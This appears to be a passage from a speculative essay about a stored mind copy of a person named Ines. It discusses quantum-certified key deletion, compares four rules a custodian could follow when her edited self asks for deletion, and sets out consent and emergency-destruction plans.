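A custodian who wanted to keep the secret could measure all the qubits in the straight way instead. It would then have to guess the diagonal bits, and its chance of guessing 100 of them correctly would be one in 2^100. It might cheat on only a few qubits, so the scheme calculates the mask from many straight bits together, so that knowing a few of them reveals almost nothing. A real system would also tolerate a few errors, since qubits are easily disturbed.

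This would help Ines only in limited circumstances. The certificate shows that the custodian gave up encrypted data it had not yet decrypted. If the panel had already decrypted the copy for a consultation, someone could have kept an ordinary duplicate. The qubits would also have to survive as long as the copy was stored, and no existing quantum memory can preserve them for years.

Another problem is that Ines could hardly fit a whole mind into qubits, so she would probably protect only the file's key this way. The certificate would then prove that the custodian had lost the key, but the encrypted file could still exist, and its secrecy would depend on ordinary encryption.

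### Four rules for deletion

A custodian could follow any of four rules when the edited Ines asks for deletion.

| Rule | Where it works well | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Delete on demand | The edit was minor | The edit removed her wish to go back, or an impostor sent the request |
| Delete after a delay | She is having a bad week, or someone is threatening her | Her indifference outlasts the delay |
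| Delete after consultation | The earlier Ines agrees | The earlier Ines refuses, and somebody still has to decide |
| Never delete | The edited Ines or a government puts pressure on the custodian | The earlier Ines no longer wants to exist |

Deletion on demand is fine when an edit has changed only someone's musical taste. For an edit like Ines's, the custodian should restrict access to the copy immediately but wait a year before destroying it. The panel could use that time to confirm who sent the request, find out whether anyone is threatening her, and offer smaller measures such as destroying the reversion key. It should also look for bad faith. The ICO lets organisations refuse a request from someone who offers to withdraw it in return for some benefit. If the edited Ines tells her old friends that she will spare the copy for $50,000, the panel should refuse her request.

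After the year, the custodian needs to know what the earlier Ines wants. Waking her just to ask whether she minds being destroyed would be cruel and may be unnecessary. Just before the edit, Ines could write down whether her later self may delete the copy, and how soon. She and the copy are almost identical at that moment, so her answer is nearly as good as the copy's own, although she can't take later events into account. If she wrote yes, the custodian could delete the copy without waking it.

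If the earlier Ines left no answer, the custodian should consult her and keep the copy if she refuses deletion. Her refusal needn't be permanent. Once the last of the old friends has died, the edited Ines's wishes should count for more. But the earlier Ines might still want to live, so a judge should weigh both claims before anyone destroys her.

Ines should also plan for an emergency in which a thief or hostile government is about to get both the copy and the key. She might rather have the copy destroyed than let strangers interrogate it, and three of her five key holders could do that within minutes by erasing their shares of the key. But if the alarm was false, nobody could bring her back. She should tell the holders to try moving the copy first, and she should define an emergency herself before the edit, because the edited Ines would have a reason to declare one.
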